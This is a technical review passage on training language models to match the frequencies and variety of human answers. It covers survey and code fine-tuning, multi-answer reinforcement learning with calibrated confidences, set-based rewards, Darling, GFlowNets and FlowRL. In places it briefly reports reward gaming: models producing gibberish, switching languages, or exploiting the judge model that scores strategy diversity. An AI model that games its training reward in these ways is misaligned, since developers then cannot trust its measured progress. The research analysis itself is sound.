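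A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give answers at the wrong rates. A 60/40 split and a 40/60 split both have a collision probability of 0.52, so a model that reverses the majority and the minority has a ratio of 1. Before training, Qwen3.5-2B had a median ratio of 0.99 on the General Social Survey, but its median total variation distance from the human answers was at least 0.32.

Adjusting the temperature can also correct the ratio without correcting the frequencies. When software applies temperature token by token, raising it doesn't always reduce repetition. Suppose a model stops immediately 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of 100 equally likely endings. Its collision probability is $0.4^2+0.6^2\times0.01\approx0.16$. A very high temperature makes stopping and continuing about equally likely, which raises the collision probability to about 0.25.

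Skobelev and colleagues therefore checked the fit to the full distribution as well. These are the ranges of the medians over the 12 combinations of model and survey:

| Distance from the human answers | Before training | With all the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.32–0.76 | 0.06–0.11 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.070–0.381 | 0.003–0.012 |
| Forward KL | 0.29–8.24 | 0.012–0.045 |
| Absolute collision gap | 0.07–0.63 | 0.02–0.03 |

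The frequencies improved greatly with the full training sets, but those sets contain 1.5 to 4.7 million answers. Total variation generally kept falling as the training set grew, and the researchers give no threshold for it as they do for the ratio. The figure of 3,000 examples therefore applies to the amount of variety, not to the frequencies.

The median ratio would be 1 even if the model were too repetitive on half the questions and too varied on the other half. The last row avoids this problem by using absolute gaps, which can't cancel out. The median gaps became small, though half of the combinations still have larger ones.

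The human answers in the table include those of respondents whose answers the models trained on. A stricter check used only respondents whom the researchers had not used to train the models or monitor training. The median ratios were then 1.03 to 1.08, and the median total variation was 0.19 to 0.28. Much of that distance is probably sampling noise, because some comparisons use only five people. Five random people from a population split 60/40 differ from that split by 0.17 on average.

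However, training and testing used the same questions, so the experiment shows only how much data it takes to match the answers for questions seen in training. All four models have at most about 4 billion parameters. The researchers did not report whether the training damaged other abilities.

### Programs by human programmers

The third experiment used CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming-contest problems. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on Python programs that the judging system had accepted. Each model then wrote 32 programs per problem at temperature 1.

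To compare two programs, they converted each to a syntax tree, which represents its structure without comments, formatting or variable names. They counted the fewest node insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into the other. The similarity is 1 minus this count divided by the total number of nodes in both trees. Two accepted solutions to a simple divisibility problem have 34 nodes each and differ by two edits, so their similarity is $1-2/68=0.97$.

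The ratios below are medians over problems for which the model wrote at least two readable programs both before and after training:

| Model | Ratio before | Ratio after | Readable programs before, % | Readable programs after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 95 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99 | 92 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14 | 90 |

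The Qwen models started out more varied than the human programmers, and the Gemma models less varied. All four moved closer to the human level, but Gemma 2 2B ended up only a little closer because it went from slightly less varied than the programmers to slightly more varied.

Nobody ran the generated programs, so the experiment doesn't show whether they were correct. The human programs had all passed the contest's tests, while a model's program counted as long as Python could parse it. Wrong programs can add variety, so a model can match the human ratio even if its correct programs are less varied than the human ones. The ratio also doesn't show whether the model's programs resemble the human ones, because it only compares programs from the same source.

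The starting ratios of the Qwen models should also be read with caution. Qwen3.5-4B's ratio covers only 986 of the 2,647 problems. Few of its outputs were readable, possibly because it wrote out its reasoning by default and had a limit of 1,024 tokens.

### New questions and other training objectives

Fine-tuning on human data does not always widen the spread of a model's answers. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 9B on 100,000 answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey and tested it on six other questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy at predicting individual respondents from 38 to 53 percent, but slightly reduced the ratio of the standard deviation of its answers within a country to that of the real answers, from 0.73 to 0.68.

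These answers came from decoding at temperature 0, which always selects the most likely token. Even a model that had learned the 60/30/10 split perfectly would then answer "more" every time, so the result doesn't show that the fine-tuned model's sampling distribution was too narrow. The Wasserstein distance from the real answers also fell, from 1.01 to 0.89.

The evidence of collapse is stronger for the models that Ziaei trained with DPO. Each training pair ranked a respondent's own answer above a different answer that someone else gave. The measure fell to 0.62 for the Qwen model and from 0.64 to 0.50 for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, and sampling at temperature 1 barely changed either result. For the tuned Tulu model, the measure was between 0.70 and 0.87 in the five Western countries but only 0.11 in Nigeria, a gap that an average over countries would hide.

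Ziaei also tried reinforcement learning with a reward proportional to how common an answer was among real people, and the measure fell to 0.21. A model maximizes this reward by always giving the most common answer, so the objective matters as much as the data.

### Narrow training data

In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) report that models' answers became less varied after ordinary fine-tuning on instruction data. They attribute this to models neglecting rare patterns in the new data and forgetting what they learned in pretraining.

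This is compatible with Skobelev and colleagues' result. Instruction datasets usually pair each request with a single response, often in a uniform style, so they teach a narrow distribution, as Karouzos and colleagues suggested for Olmo 3. Ordinary fine-tuning can preserve the variation among people when the data contains it. *Learning to vary* (2025) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B came closer to the variability of human writers after fine-tuning on several people's continuations of each text.

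Some researchers change the loss to protect variety, but this can pull a model away from the right distribution when the data already has it. Klypa and Cherednichenko show that one such loss, GEM, is equivalent to training a sharpened copy of the model's distribution to match the data, so at the optimum the unsharpened distribution is flatter than the data. If the sharpening temperature is 0.7 and the data is split 60/30/10, the optimum is about 53/32/15, though in practice fine-tuning usually stops before reaching it. Their own loss, TOFU, gives extra weight to tokens to which the model assigns too little probability, and they acknowledge that it no longer optimizes a well-defined statistic. Such losses make answers more diffuse, which helps when the data is too narrow, but ordinary cross-entropy is better when the data has the right frequencies.

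### Whether counting the answers is enough

Someone who has collected answers to a question can also use the observed shares directly, without a model. Huang, Li and Shao (2025) compared the two approaches on five surveys in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*. They drew between 1,000 and 4,000 respondents from each survey and used them to estimate the answers of demographic subgroups in the full dataset.

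The answer shares observed in the raw sample had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135 from the full data. Fine-tuning on those shares, much as Suh and colleagues and Cao and colleagues did, reduced the distance to 0.121 with Qwen3-4B and 0.119 with Qwen3-32B, but raised it to 0.139 with Llama 3 8B. Depending on the survey, a fine-tuned model was closer to the full data than the raw sample was for only 48 to 63 percent of subgroups.

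The paper's own method adds a second stage of training. It estimates how answers shift when one characteristic changes, such as living in a city instead of the countryside, by pooling data from many pairs of subgroups. It then uses this shift to correct the smaller subgroup in each pair. This lowered the distance to between 0.103 and 0.113, and matched the accuracy of the raw data with 53 to 69 percent fewer respondents. The theory behind the method assumes that characteristics affect answers independently, which is often untrue, but the method still worked on these surveys. With large samples, every method was only marginally better than counting.

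## Rewarding one response that lists several answers

Many tasks have several acceptable answers but no data on how often each should appear. A doctor with incomplete information, for example, wants a list of plausible diagnoses, ideally with a probability for each. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026; presented at ICML 2026 as *Escaping the Mode*) trains a model to write such lists using Multi-Answer Reinforcement Learning. The model reasons once and then writes exactly $K$ distinct answers, and the whole list gets one reward. Verbalized sampling also asks for several answers at once, but it relies on the prompt alone.

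### Counting the correct answers

If the model lists the answers $a_1,\dots,a_K$ and $\mathcal{Y}^*$ is the set of accepted answers, the reward is the number of listed answers in that set:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf 1[a_i\in\mathcal{Y}^*]$$

Suppose a patient has two accepted diagnoses, pneumonia and bronchitis, and the model must list three.

| Listed answers | Reward |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia, tuberculosis, bronchitis | 2 |
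| Pneumonia, bronchitis, asthma | 2 |
| Pneumonia, tuberculosis, asthma | 1 |
| Pneumonia, pneumonia, bronchitis | 0 |

The last list earns nothing because a format rule cancels the reward if any answer is repeated. Without this rule, the model could write "pneumonia" three times and score 3. Neither the order of the answers nor the choice of wrong answer affects the reward. At least one answer has to be wrong here because the prompt requires three.

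Training again uses GRPO. If these four lists were a whole group, their average reward would be 1.25. Subtracting that average would give the first two lists a score of +0.75, the third −0.25 and the last −1.25. Each score applies to the entire response, so the update also makes the first list's wrong answer, "tuberculosis", more likely.

What the reward encourages depends on $K$ and on the number of accepted answers, $N$:

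| Accepted answers | Listed answers | Effect of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ordinary training on right or wrong answers |
| 1 | More than 1 | 1 if any listed answer is right, otherwise 0 |
| More than 1 | Fewer than $N$ | Highest for any $K$ accepted answers |
| More than 1 | $N$ or more | Highest for any list that includes every accepted answer |

The second case corresponds to a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test an early OpenAI programming model. To reduce noise, they drew more samples than they needed. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the estimate for one problem is

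$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ of the samples, picked at random, include a correct one. With 2 correct samples out of 10 and $k=3$, this is $1-56/120=0.53$.

The attempts in pass@k are normally independent, whereas a list avoids repeats. Suppose a patient has exactly one of four diseases, with probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent. A collapsed model that always names the first disease is right 50 percent of the time, however many attempts it gets. Three independent draws at the correct frequencies include the right disease 70 percent of the time, and a list of the top three includes it 95 percent of the time. The same list would be best if the probabilities were 28, 26, 24 and 22 percent, so rewarding the list teaches the model which answers are most likely but not how likely they are.

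### Results on three tasks

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks to list three answers to each problem. In DDXPlus, the model reads a patient's symptoms and history, and several diagnoses count as correct. A modified version of HotPotQA contains trivia questions with one right answer, but some of the paragraphs needed to find it are missing. In MBPP, the model writes short Python programs, which are checked with tests.

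The researchers compared list training with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a single right answer. They drew three separate samples from the ordinary model to form a set. They also gave the list prompt to the ordinary model and to the untrained model. They report distinctness as a share for the first two tasks and as a count out of three for programs. The token figures cover all three answers.

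| Task and method | Correct answers | Distinctness | First answer right, % | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: three separate samples | 0.62 | 0.62 | 50 | 1,191 |
| Diagnosis: ordinary model, list prompt | 0.67 | 0.99 | 42 | 695 |
| Diagnosis: untrained model, list prompt | 0.31 | 0.93 | 24 | 1,131 |
| Diagnosis: list training | 0.79 | 1.00 | 42 | 677 |
| Trivia: three separate samples | 0.17 | 0.59 | 19 | 1,466 |
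| Trivia: ordinary model, list prompt | 0.23 | 1.00 | 17 | 551 |
| Trivia: untrained model, list prompt | 0.20 | 0.75 | 17 | 1,265 |
| Trivia: list training | 0.27 | 1.00 | 19 | 544 |
| Programs: three separate samples | 0.98 | 2.09 | 29 | 512 |
| Programs: ordinary model, list prompt | 0.95 | 1.93 | 35 | 695 |
| Programs: untrained model, list prompt | 0.91 | 1.94 | 34 | 665 |
| Programs: list training | 1.35 | 2.98 | 49 | 235 |

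List training found the most correct answers on every task, but the units for this measure, "coverage", are inconsistent. Puri and colleagues define it as the share of listed answers that are correct, but the values for programs exceed 1, so they must be counts. On the trivia questions, list training scored 0.27. If that were the share of correct answers, 81 percent of the three-answer lists would contain the right answer, but the paper puts the success rate below 30 percent, so 0.27 is the success rate itself. Separate samples scored 0.17, which can't be a success rate, because a randomly picked sample is right 19 percent of the time and a set of three can't include the right answer less often than that. The fairer comparison is with the ordinary model using the list prompt, which scored 0.23.

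The diagnosis figures are also hard to interpret, because 0.79 could be a share or a count. If 79 percent of all listed diagnoses were right and the first was right only 42 percent of the time, the other two would have to be right 98 percent of the time. As a count, 0.79 would mean less than one right diagnosis per list. In a separate test with lists of two to five diagnoses, the values must be shares, because they fell from 0.78 to 0.62 while the number of right diagnoses rose, according to the text. Those shares are equivalent to 1.6 right diagnoses in a list of two and 3.1 in a list of five. The gain from 0.67 to 0.79 between the two kinds of list is therefore more informative than either value alone.

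On diagnoses, list training produced more right answers but made the first answer less accurate, at 42 percent compared with 50 percent for the ordinary model. On programs, the first answer's accuracy was 49 percent after list training and 29 percent for the ordinary model. But the ordinary model was a weak baseline there, since the untrained model scored 34 percent with the list prompt.

A list used 37 to 57 percent as many tokens as three separate samples, because the model did not repeat its reasoning. For diagnoses and trivia, the ordinary model achieved nearly all of this saving with the list prompt alone. Training accounted for the saving only on programs.

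The distinctness scores overstate how different the answers are. Two programs count as different if their syntax trees differ. In one printed example, three programs check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of them convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ slightly in what they store along the way. The third divides by ten until it reaches zero, so it wrongly counts 0 as having no digits. The printed diagnoses for one patient include both "pleuritis" and "pleurisy", which are names for the same condition.

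### Why honest confidences earn the most

A second version of the method also trains the model to state a confidence $q_i$ for each answer, meaning the chance that the answer is correct. It extends a single-answer method by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which subtracts a penalty called the Brier score. With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

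$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

If an answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on the stated confidence $q$, and it is zero when $q=p$, so the model minimizes the penalty by reporting its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model maximizes it by giving the answer most likely to be right.

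Some other penalties that reward honesty lack the second property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a total reward of 0. An honest attempt with a 50 percent chance of being right gets $0.5-\ln 2=-0.19$ on average, so the model would score higher by being wrong on purpose. Damani and colleagues show that a penalty must be bounded to avoid this problem.

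For a list, Puri and colleagues subtract the average penalty from the number of correct answers:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K}c_i-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-c_i)^2$$

In the earlier example, suppose the model gives pneumonia a confidence of 0.9, tuberculosis 0.3 and bronchitis 0.6. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.16, which average 0.087, so the reward is 1.91. The same argument for honesty applies to each answer. With honest confidences, an answer adds $p-p(1-p)/K$ to the expected reward, which again increases with $p$.

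When a question has one correct answer, a further format rule cancels the reward if the confidences add up to more than 1. Honest confidences never break this rule, because at most one of the listed answers can be correct. When several answers can be correct, honest confidences may add up to more than 1.

### How well the confidences matched

To measure expected calibration error, the researchers grouped answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. "List only" in this table means training without the confidence penalty.

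| Calibration error | First answer: single answer with penalty | First answer: list only | First answer: list with penalty | All answers: list only | All answers: list with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Trivia | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Programs | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

With the penalty, calibration improved and the model found nearly as many correct answers as with list training alone, and slightly more on programs. But the confidences were accurate only for diagnoses. On trivia, the first answer's confidence was much less accurate after list training than after single-answer training. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the model still making its confidences add up to 1 after reinforcement learning, even though most of its lists did not contain the right answer.

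In a printed medical example, the model again gave confidences that add up to exactly 1, with 0.45 for pulmonary embolism, 0.35 for pneumonia and 0.20 for tuberculosis. The patient had nine accepted diagnoses, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism, so the confidences did not need to sum to 1.

*Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) makes the competition between answers explicit by requiring the model to distribute a total probability of 1 over all possible answers, with a "none of the above" entry when nobody can list them all. After reinforcement learning on medical questions, Qwen3-4B had a calibration error of 0.052 on a broad knowledge test, compared with 0.174 when the model gave one answer and one confidence. On olympiad mathematics, where rival answers are hard to think of, the distribution prompt lowered accuracy from 73 to 67 percent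 before training, but training raised it to 74 percent. The penalty covers only the chosen answer, so if that answer gets 0.6, the reward doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining 0.4 among the others.

### Whether counting encourages enough variety

*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a later study with some of the same researchers, found list training less effective. They argue that a list lets a model vary its answers but gives it little reason to do so beyond avoiding exact duplicates. Their method, VPO, uses tasks whose score has several parts, such as the separate tests for a program. It draws random sets of weights for the parts, finds the best answer in the list under each set, and averages those answers' scores.

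Suppose one program passes only the first of two tests and another passes only the second. If the tests have weights $w$ and $1-w$, with $w$ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the higher of the two scores is $\max(w,1-w)$, which averages 0.75. If both programs passed only the first test, the higher score would average 0.5, so the reward is greater for answers with different strengths.

The table shows the best score among 30 answers, with the parts weighted as in ordinary training:

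| Task | Untrained, separate answers | Ordinary training | List training | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.633 | 0.832 |
| Mazes | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.436 | 0.593 |
| Chains of five clues | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.267 | 0.279 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.905 | 0.952 |

Plain list training did worse than ordinary training on two tasks, about the same on mazes, and did better only on the chains of clues. VPO beat both on every task, though the untrained model did best on mazes. On a harder programming test, ordinary training was still better when the model had only one attempt. VPO also helps little when the same answer does best on every part of the score.

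### Using the list as a distribution

Picking one entry at random gives every entry equal odds, as it would with a list from a model without this training. The reward also doesn't control which valid answers make the list. If a user asks for a random US state and the model lists three, any three states earn the full reward, so a model that always lists California, Texas and New York is optimal even though the other 47 states never appear. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation for opinions. Its reward includes the share of human perspectives that a response covers, so a rare view counts as much as a common one.

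Giving answers unequal odds requires trained probabilities, but the confidences from this method don't necessarily match the target odds. All three answers to the parks question are valid, so if the reward accepts all of them, the calibrated confidence for each is 1. Rescaling these confidences to add up to 1 gives each answer a probability of one third instead of the 60/30/10 target.

The penalty could teach the model the right frequencies if each training example counted only one randomly chosen resident's answer as correct. "More" would then be correct 60 percent of the time, "the same" 30 percent and "less" 10 percent, so those would be the calibrated confidences. A program could draw answers from the list in those proportions. Puri and colleagues did not test this, and it would need the same kind of human data as ordinary fine-tuning. As with verbalized sampling, answers left off the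 list would never be drawn.

Asking for more lists recovers only some of the missing answers. For each of 5,000 patients, Puri and colleagues compared ten lists of three diagnoses with 30 separate answers from the ordinary model. The lists contained about eight different diagnoses on average, and the separate answers about four. Each diagnosis in the lists still appeared almost four times on average. The format rule forbids repeats only within a response, so the model isn't penalized for writing the same list every time.

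## Rewarding several independent samples together

A model trained to list several answers can still write the same list every time. Other training methods draw several independent samples for each prompt, as if a user had sent the same request repeatedly, and reward the model when the samples differ. The model generates each sample without access to the others, so it can earn this reward only by spreading out its sampling distribution.

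### One score for a whole set

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a general framework for this, called set reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward of one sample. The set version draws $n$ independent samples from the model $\pi$ and maximizes the expected score $f$ of the whole set:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi}\bigl[f(y_1,\dots,y_n)\bigr]$$

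The number of different answers among the samples qualifies as a set score, because it makes the value of an answer depend on what else the model tends to produce. Maximizing the average reward of the samples is the same as ordinary training, so the average doesn't qualify.

All the samples in a set share one learning signal, which is the set's score minus the average score $\bar f$ of sets for that prompt. The gradient is

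$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(f(y_1,\dots,y_n)-\bar f\,\bigr)\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla\ln\pi(y_i)\Bigr]$$

Training therefore needs several sets to compare for each prompt, and drawing each set separately would take many samples. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid et al., 2026) instead reuses a few samples in many overlapping sets. It draws eight responses to a prompt, forms all 70 possible sets of four, scores each set, and subtracts the average of the 70 scores from each score. Each response belongs to 35 sets, and its advantage is the average of those sets' adjusted scores. A standard algorithm such as GRPO can then use this advantage in place of its own. On average, the resulting gradient estimate is a positive multiple of the exact gradient, and it needs no more samples than ordinary training.

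The set score in Poly-EPO multiplies the average reward by the variety of reasoning strategies:

$$f=\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r(y_i)\Bigr)\times\frac{\text{number of different strategies}}{n}$$

A second language model groups the eight responses by strategy, ignoring their wording and final answers. It puts gibberish and unexplained guesses in a separate category that doesn't count towards variety, because models sometimes learned to produce such responses during training.

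Suppose seven of the eight responses solve a problem correctly with the same strategy. The advantages then depend on the eighth:

| The eighth response | Its advantage | Advantage of each other response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, new strategy | +0.125 | −0.018 |
| Wrong, new strategy | +0.063 | −0.009 |
| Correct, same strategy | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, same strategy | −0.031 | +0.004 |

With ordinary training, the model would learn nothing from the two cases where all eight responses are correct, and the wrong response in the other two would become less likely. With this method, a wrong response that uses a new strategy becomes more likely, and the correct ones become less likely. Orney and colleagues intend this, because a strategy that fails at first may succeed after more training.

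### What these rewards favour

The simplest set score is pass@k, which is 1 if at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If the correct answers have probabilities $p_1,p_2,\dots$ that add up to $p$, the expected score is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Only the total $p$ appears in this formula, so the reward does not depend on how the model divides that total among the correct answers. Likewise, in the advantages that Orney and colleagues derive for this score, every correct sample gets $(1-p)^k$, whether its answer is common or rare, and every wrong one gets $-p(1-p)^{k-1}$. Independent samples are allowed to repeat an answer, unlike the lists of Puri and colleagues.

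Counting the different correct answers among the $k$ samples does affect the division. Answer $i$ appears at least once with probability $1-(1-p_i)^k$, so the expected count is

$$\sum_i\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^k\bigr]$$

A small increase in $p_i$ raises this sum at a rate of $k(1-p_i)^{k-1}$. For $k$ of 2 or more, the rate is higher for rarer answers, so moving probability from a common correct answer to a rarer one always helps until the two are equal. The maximum is therefore an even split. These are the scores for three correct answers and four samples:

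| Division of probability, % | Pass@4 | Expected number of different correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 1 | 1.69 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 1 | 2.08 |
| Equal thirds | 1 | 2.41 |

Neither reward can train a model to match a target distribution with unequal probabilities. On the parks question, where the target is 60/30/10, a model that always answers "more" gets the maximum pass@4 reward. When the reward is the number of different answers, a model that splits its answers equally among the three options scores higher on average than one that matches the target exactly.

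When every sample is correct, the expected Poly-EPO score is this same sum divided by $n$, with strategies in place of answers, so it too is highest when the strategies are equally likely. But its treatment of wrong responses can lower accuracy. Suppose only one strategy works, while the model can come up with an unlimited number of different strategies that fail. If it uses the working strategy with probability $p$, the expected score for sets of $n$ is

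$$p-\frac{n-1}{n}\,p^2$$

For sets of four, this is highest at $p=2/3$, so a model that maximized it would be wrong a third of the time. The share of correct responses that maximizes it rises to about 87 percent with two working strategies and 100 percent with three, so the danger is greatest for problems with very few good approaches. A reward that counts only different *correct* answers avoids this danger, because wrong answers never add to the count.

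Hamid and colleagues prove a related result for a similar score that is zero when all the samples are alike. Once a single successful action becomes likely enough, the objective stops pushing the model to make it more likely. They say this protects against collapse, which is true when other successful actions exist.

### Diversity and accuracy after set training

Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems, comparing Poly-EPO with ordinary GRPO and with a version that adds a diversity bonus to each response's reward. Across six test sets, Poly-EPO's advantage grew with the number of attempts, and its pass@k was up to 20 percent higher. With about 32 or more attempts, the untrained base model outperformed both versions of GRPO, so GRPO training had reduced the model's ability to find rarer solutions.

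Under GRPO, the number of different strategies among correct responses fell after about 200 training steps. It stayed roughly constant with the bonus and rose steadily under Poly-EPO. The same model measured these strategies and supplied the training signal, so part of the rise could come from responses that exploit its errors. Orney and colleagues list this kind of reward hacking as a limitation.

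Another experiment used a task where nobody has to judge whether two strategies differ. The model had to find a pair of numbers satisfying an equation such as $y=x^2+3x+7$, which has infinitely many solutions, and each distinct pair counted as a separate strategy. On this task and a multiplication task, GRPO quickly settled on one successful approach, while Poly-EPO found more than five times as many.

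Final answers also varied more under Poly-EPO. When Orney and colleagues took a majority vote over many responses to each mathematics problem, the winning answer had a smaller share of the votes under Poly-EPO than under either version of GRPO. As the number of votes grew, Poly-EPO's winning answer was still correct at least as often as those from both versions of GRPO. But most of these problems have one correct answer, so a smaller vote share can also mean that more individual responses are wrong.

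The Poly-EPO paper plots pass@k curves but gives no figures for accuracy on a single attempt. Hamid and colleagues report this accuracy for small neural networks that follow instructions in grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys. Their method modifies PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. They also tested REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm.

| Success on one attempt, % | Before training | REINFORCE | PPO | Set version of PPO |
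|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.2 | 80.2 |
| Pick up an object | 21.4 | 39.8 | 33.4 | 63.2 |
| Follow a sequence of instructions | 20.2 | 45.4 | 32.2 | 47.0 |
| Hardest mixed tasks | 20.6 | 33.4 | 38.8 | 45.2 |
| Cross four rooms | 70.4 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 92.4 |

The set version did best on every task. The networks could not solve many of the layouts at first, so exploring more widely could improve their accuracy as well as their variety. On another task, finding triangles in a graph, the set version found more distinct valid triangles than PPO but produced slightly fewer valid ones overall. The triangle task is closer to the case of a chatbot that already gives good answers and only needs to vary them.

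Set reinforcement learning doesn't have to reward variety. For example, *SPIRAL* (2026) averages over overlapping sets in the same way, but its score has no diversity term.

### Multiplying quality by difference

A simpler method keeps a separate reward for each response but makes it depend on the others. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply a response's quality score by the share of other responses in the group that differ from it in meaning. In their example, the model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them make the same pun on "bug". Each of these two differs from two of the three other jokes, so its quality score is multiplied by two thirds. The other two jokes keep their full scores. They use a trained classifier to identify equivalent responses.

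The method, Darling, improved both the quality and variety of responses when Li and colleagues used it to train two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts. The quality columns in this table show how often a judge model preferred the responses to those of a reference model, and the last column shows the number of distinct responses on *NoveltyBench*. Standardization means dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group. GRPO normally does this, but Darling does not.

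| | AlpacaEval 2, % | Creative writing, % | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 31.9 | 7.1 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| GRPO without standardization | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Darling with standardization | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Darling | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before training | 44.6 | 17.7 | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 73.3 | 89.7 | 2.31 |
| Darling | 80.4 | 91.2 | 4.26 |

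For the 8B model, dropping the standardization alone accounts for about 60 percent of Darling's lead in quality over GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 90 percent on creative writing. But it barely affected the variety of GRPO's responses, so the diversity reward was necessary to keep the number of distinct responses from collapsing. On a set of hard prompts, the 8B model scored 31.1 percent with Darling and 33.9 percent with GRPO, a difference within the margin of error.

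Darling also improved single-sample accuracy in mathematics. Averaged over four competition benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 26.9 percent of problems on one attempt after training with Darling, compared with 23.4 percent after GRPO. With 128 attempts, it solved 61.0 percent after Darling and 53.4 percent after GRPO. For the 14B model, Darling's gains over GRPO were 1.9 points with one attempt and 10.2 points with 128.

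The results depend heavily on how difference is measured. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of differences in meaning, the mathematics model learned to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was. Its accuracy on one attempt fell to 22.5 percent, below GRPO's.

Darling's reward also favours equal frequencies among equally good answers. If an answer has quality $r_i$ and the model gives it with probability $q_i$, its expected reward is $r_i(1-q_i)$. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, so without a KL penalty it settles where every answer the model still gives has the same expected reward. If those answers have equal quality scores, they also have equal probabilities.

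Using the target probabilities as quality scores to teach an uneven target can eliminate the rarest answer, even though the reward is meant to protect variety. On the parks question, the scores would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training would settle at 67/33/0. The first two answers would then each earn 0.2, while even the first appearance of "less" would earn only 0.1.

### Answers in proportion to their reward

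Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are models trained to produce each outcome with a probability proportional to its reward. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* applied this idea to fine-tuning language models. A basic form of the loss for an answer $y$ with a positive reward $R(y)$ is

$$\bigl(\ln Z+\ln Q(y)-\ln R(y)\bigr)^2$$

$Q(y)$ is the model's probability for answer $y$, and $Z$ is a learned number for each prompt. The loss is zero for every answer only when $Q(y)=R(y)/Z$. If the reward $R(y)$ equals the target probability, $Z$ is 1 and the model's frequencies match the target.

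The rewards only need to be in the right proportions. For the parks question, they could be 6, 3 and 1, with $Z=10$. If the model starts by giving each answer a probability of one third, the expression inside the brackets is −0.59 for "more", whose probability is too low, and +1.20 for "less", whose probability is too high. Reducing the loss raises the first probability and lowers the second. The 2023 experiments used a more elaborate loss that also compares partial answers but has the same optimum.

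This explains why the paper's fine-tuned model produced nearly uniform random integers while ordinary reinforcement learning failed. Reinforcement learning gave every valid number the same reward, so it didn't correct the model's preferences among them. The GFlowNet loss can also learn from answers the model did not recently produce, such as stored answers or samples drawn at a higher temperature. That should help with rare outcomes, which a small group of fresh samples usually misses.

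Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted the method to long mathematical reasoning and programming. They describe it as matching the reward distribution instead of maximizing reward. However, their target is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. This is the same optimum as in ordinary training with a KL penalty, except that $\beta$ now multiplies the reward instead of dividing it. Their value of 15 corresponds to a penalty of about 0.067.

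FlowRL therefore doesn't make an answer's probability proportional to its reward. If the starting model gave the three parks answers equally often and their rewards were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, "more" would become about 90 times as likely as "the same", because $e^{15\times0.3}\approx 90$. To produce the target $P$, the reward would have to be $\bigl(\ln P(y)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\bigr)/\beta$. The version used in the experiments also standardizes rewards and divides log probabilities by response length. For two 100-token responses, dividing by length multiplies the effect of a reward gap on their log odds by 100, which makes the optimum even more concentrated.

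FlowRL did improve average accuracy. The table shows the average over 16 samples per problem, so these are single-sample results.

| Accuracy, % | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, six mathematics benchmarks | 32.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, six mathematics benchmarks | 43.3 | 38.3 | 48.4 |
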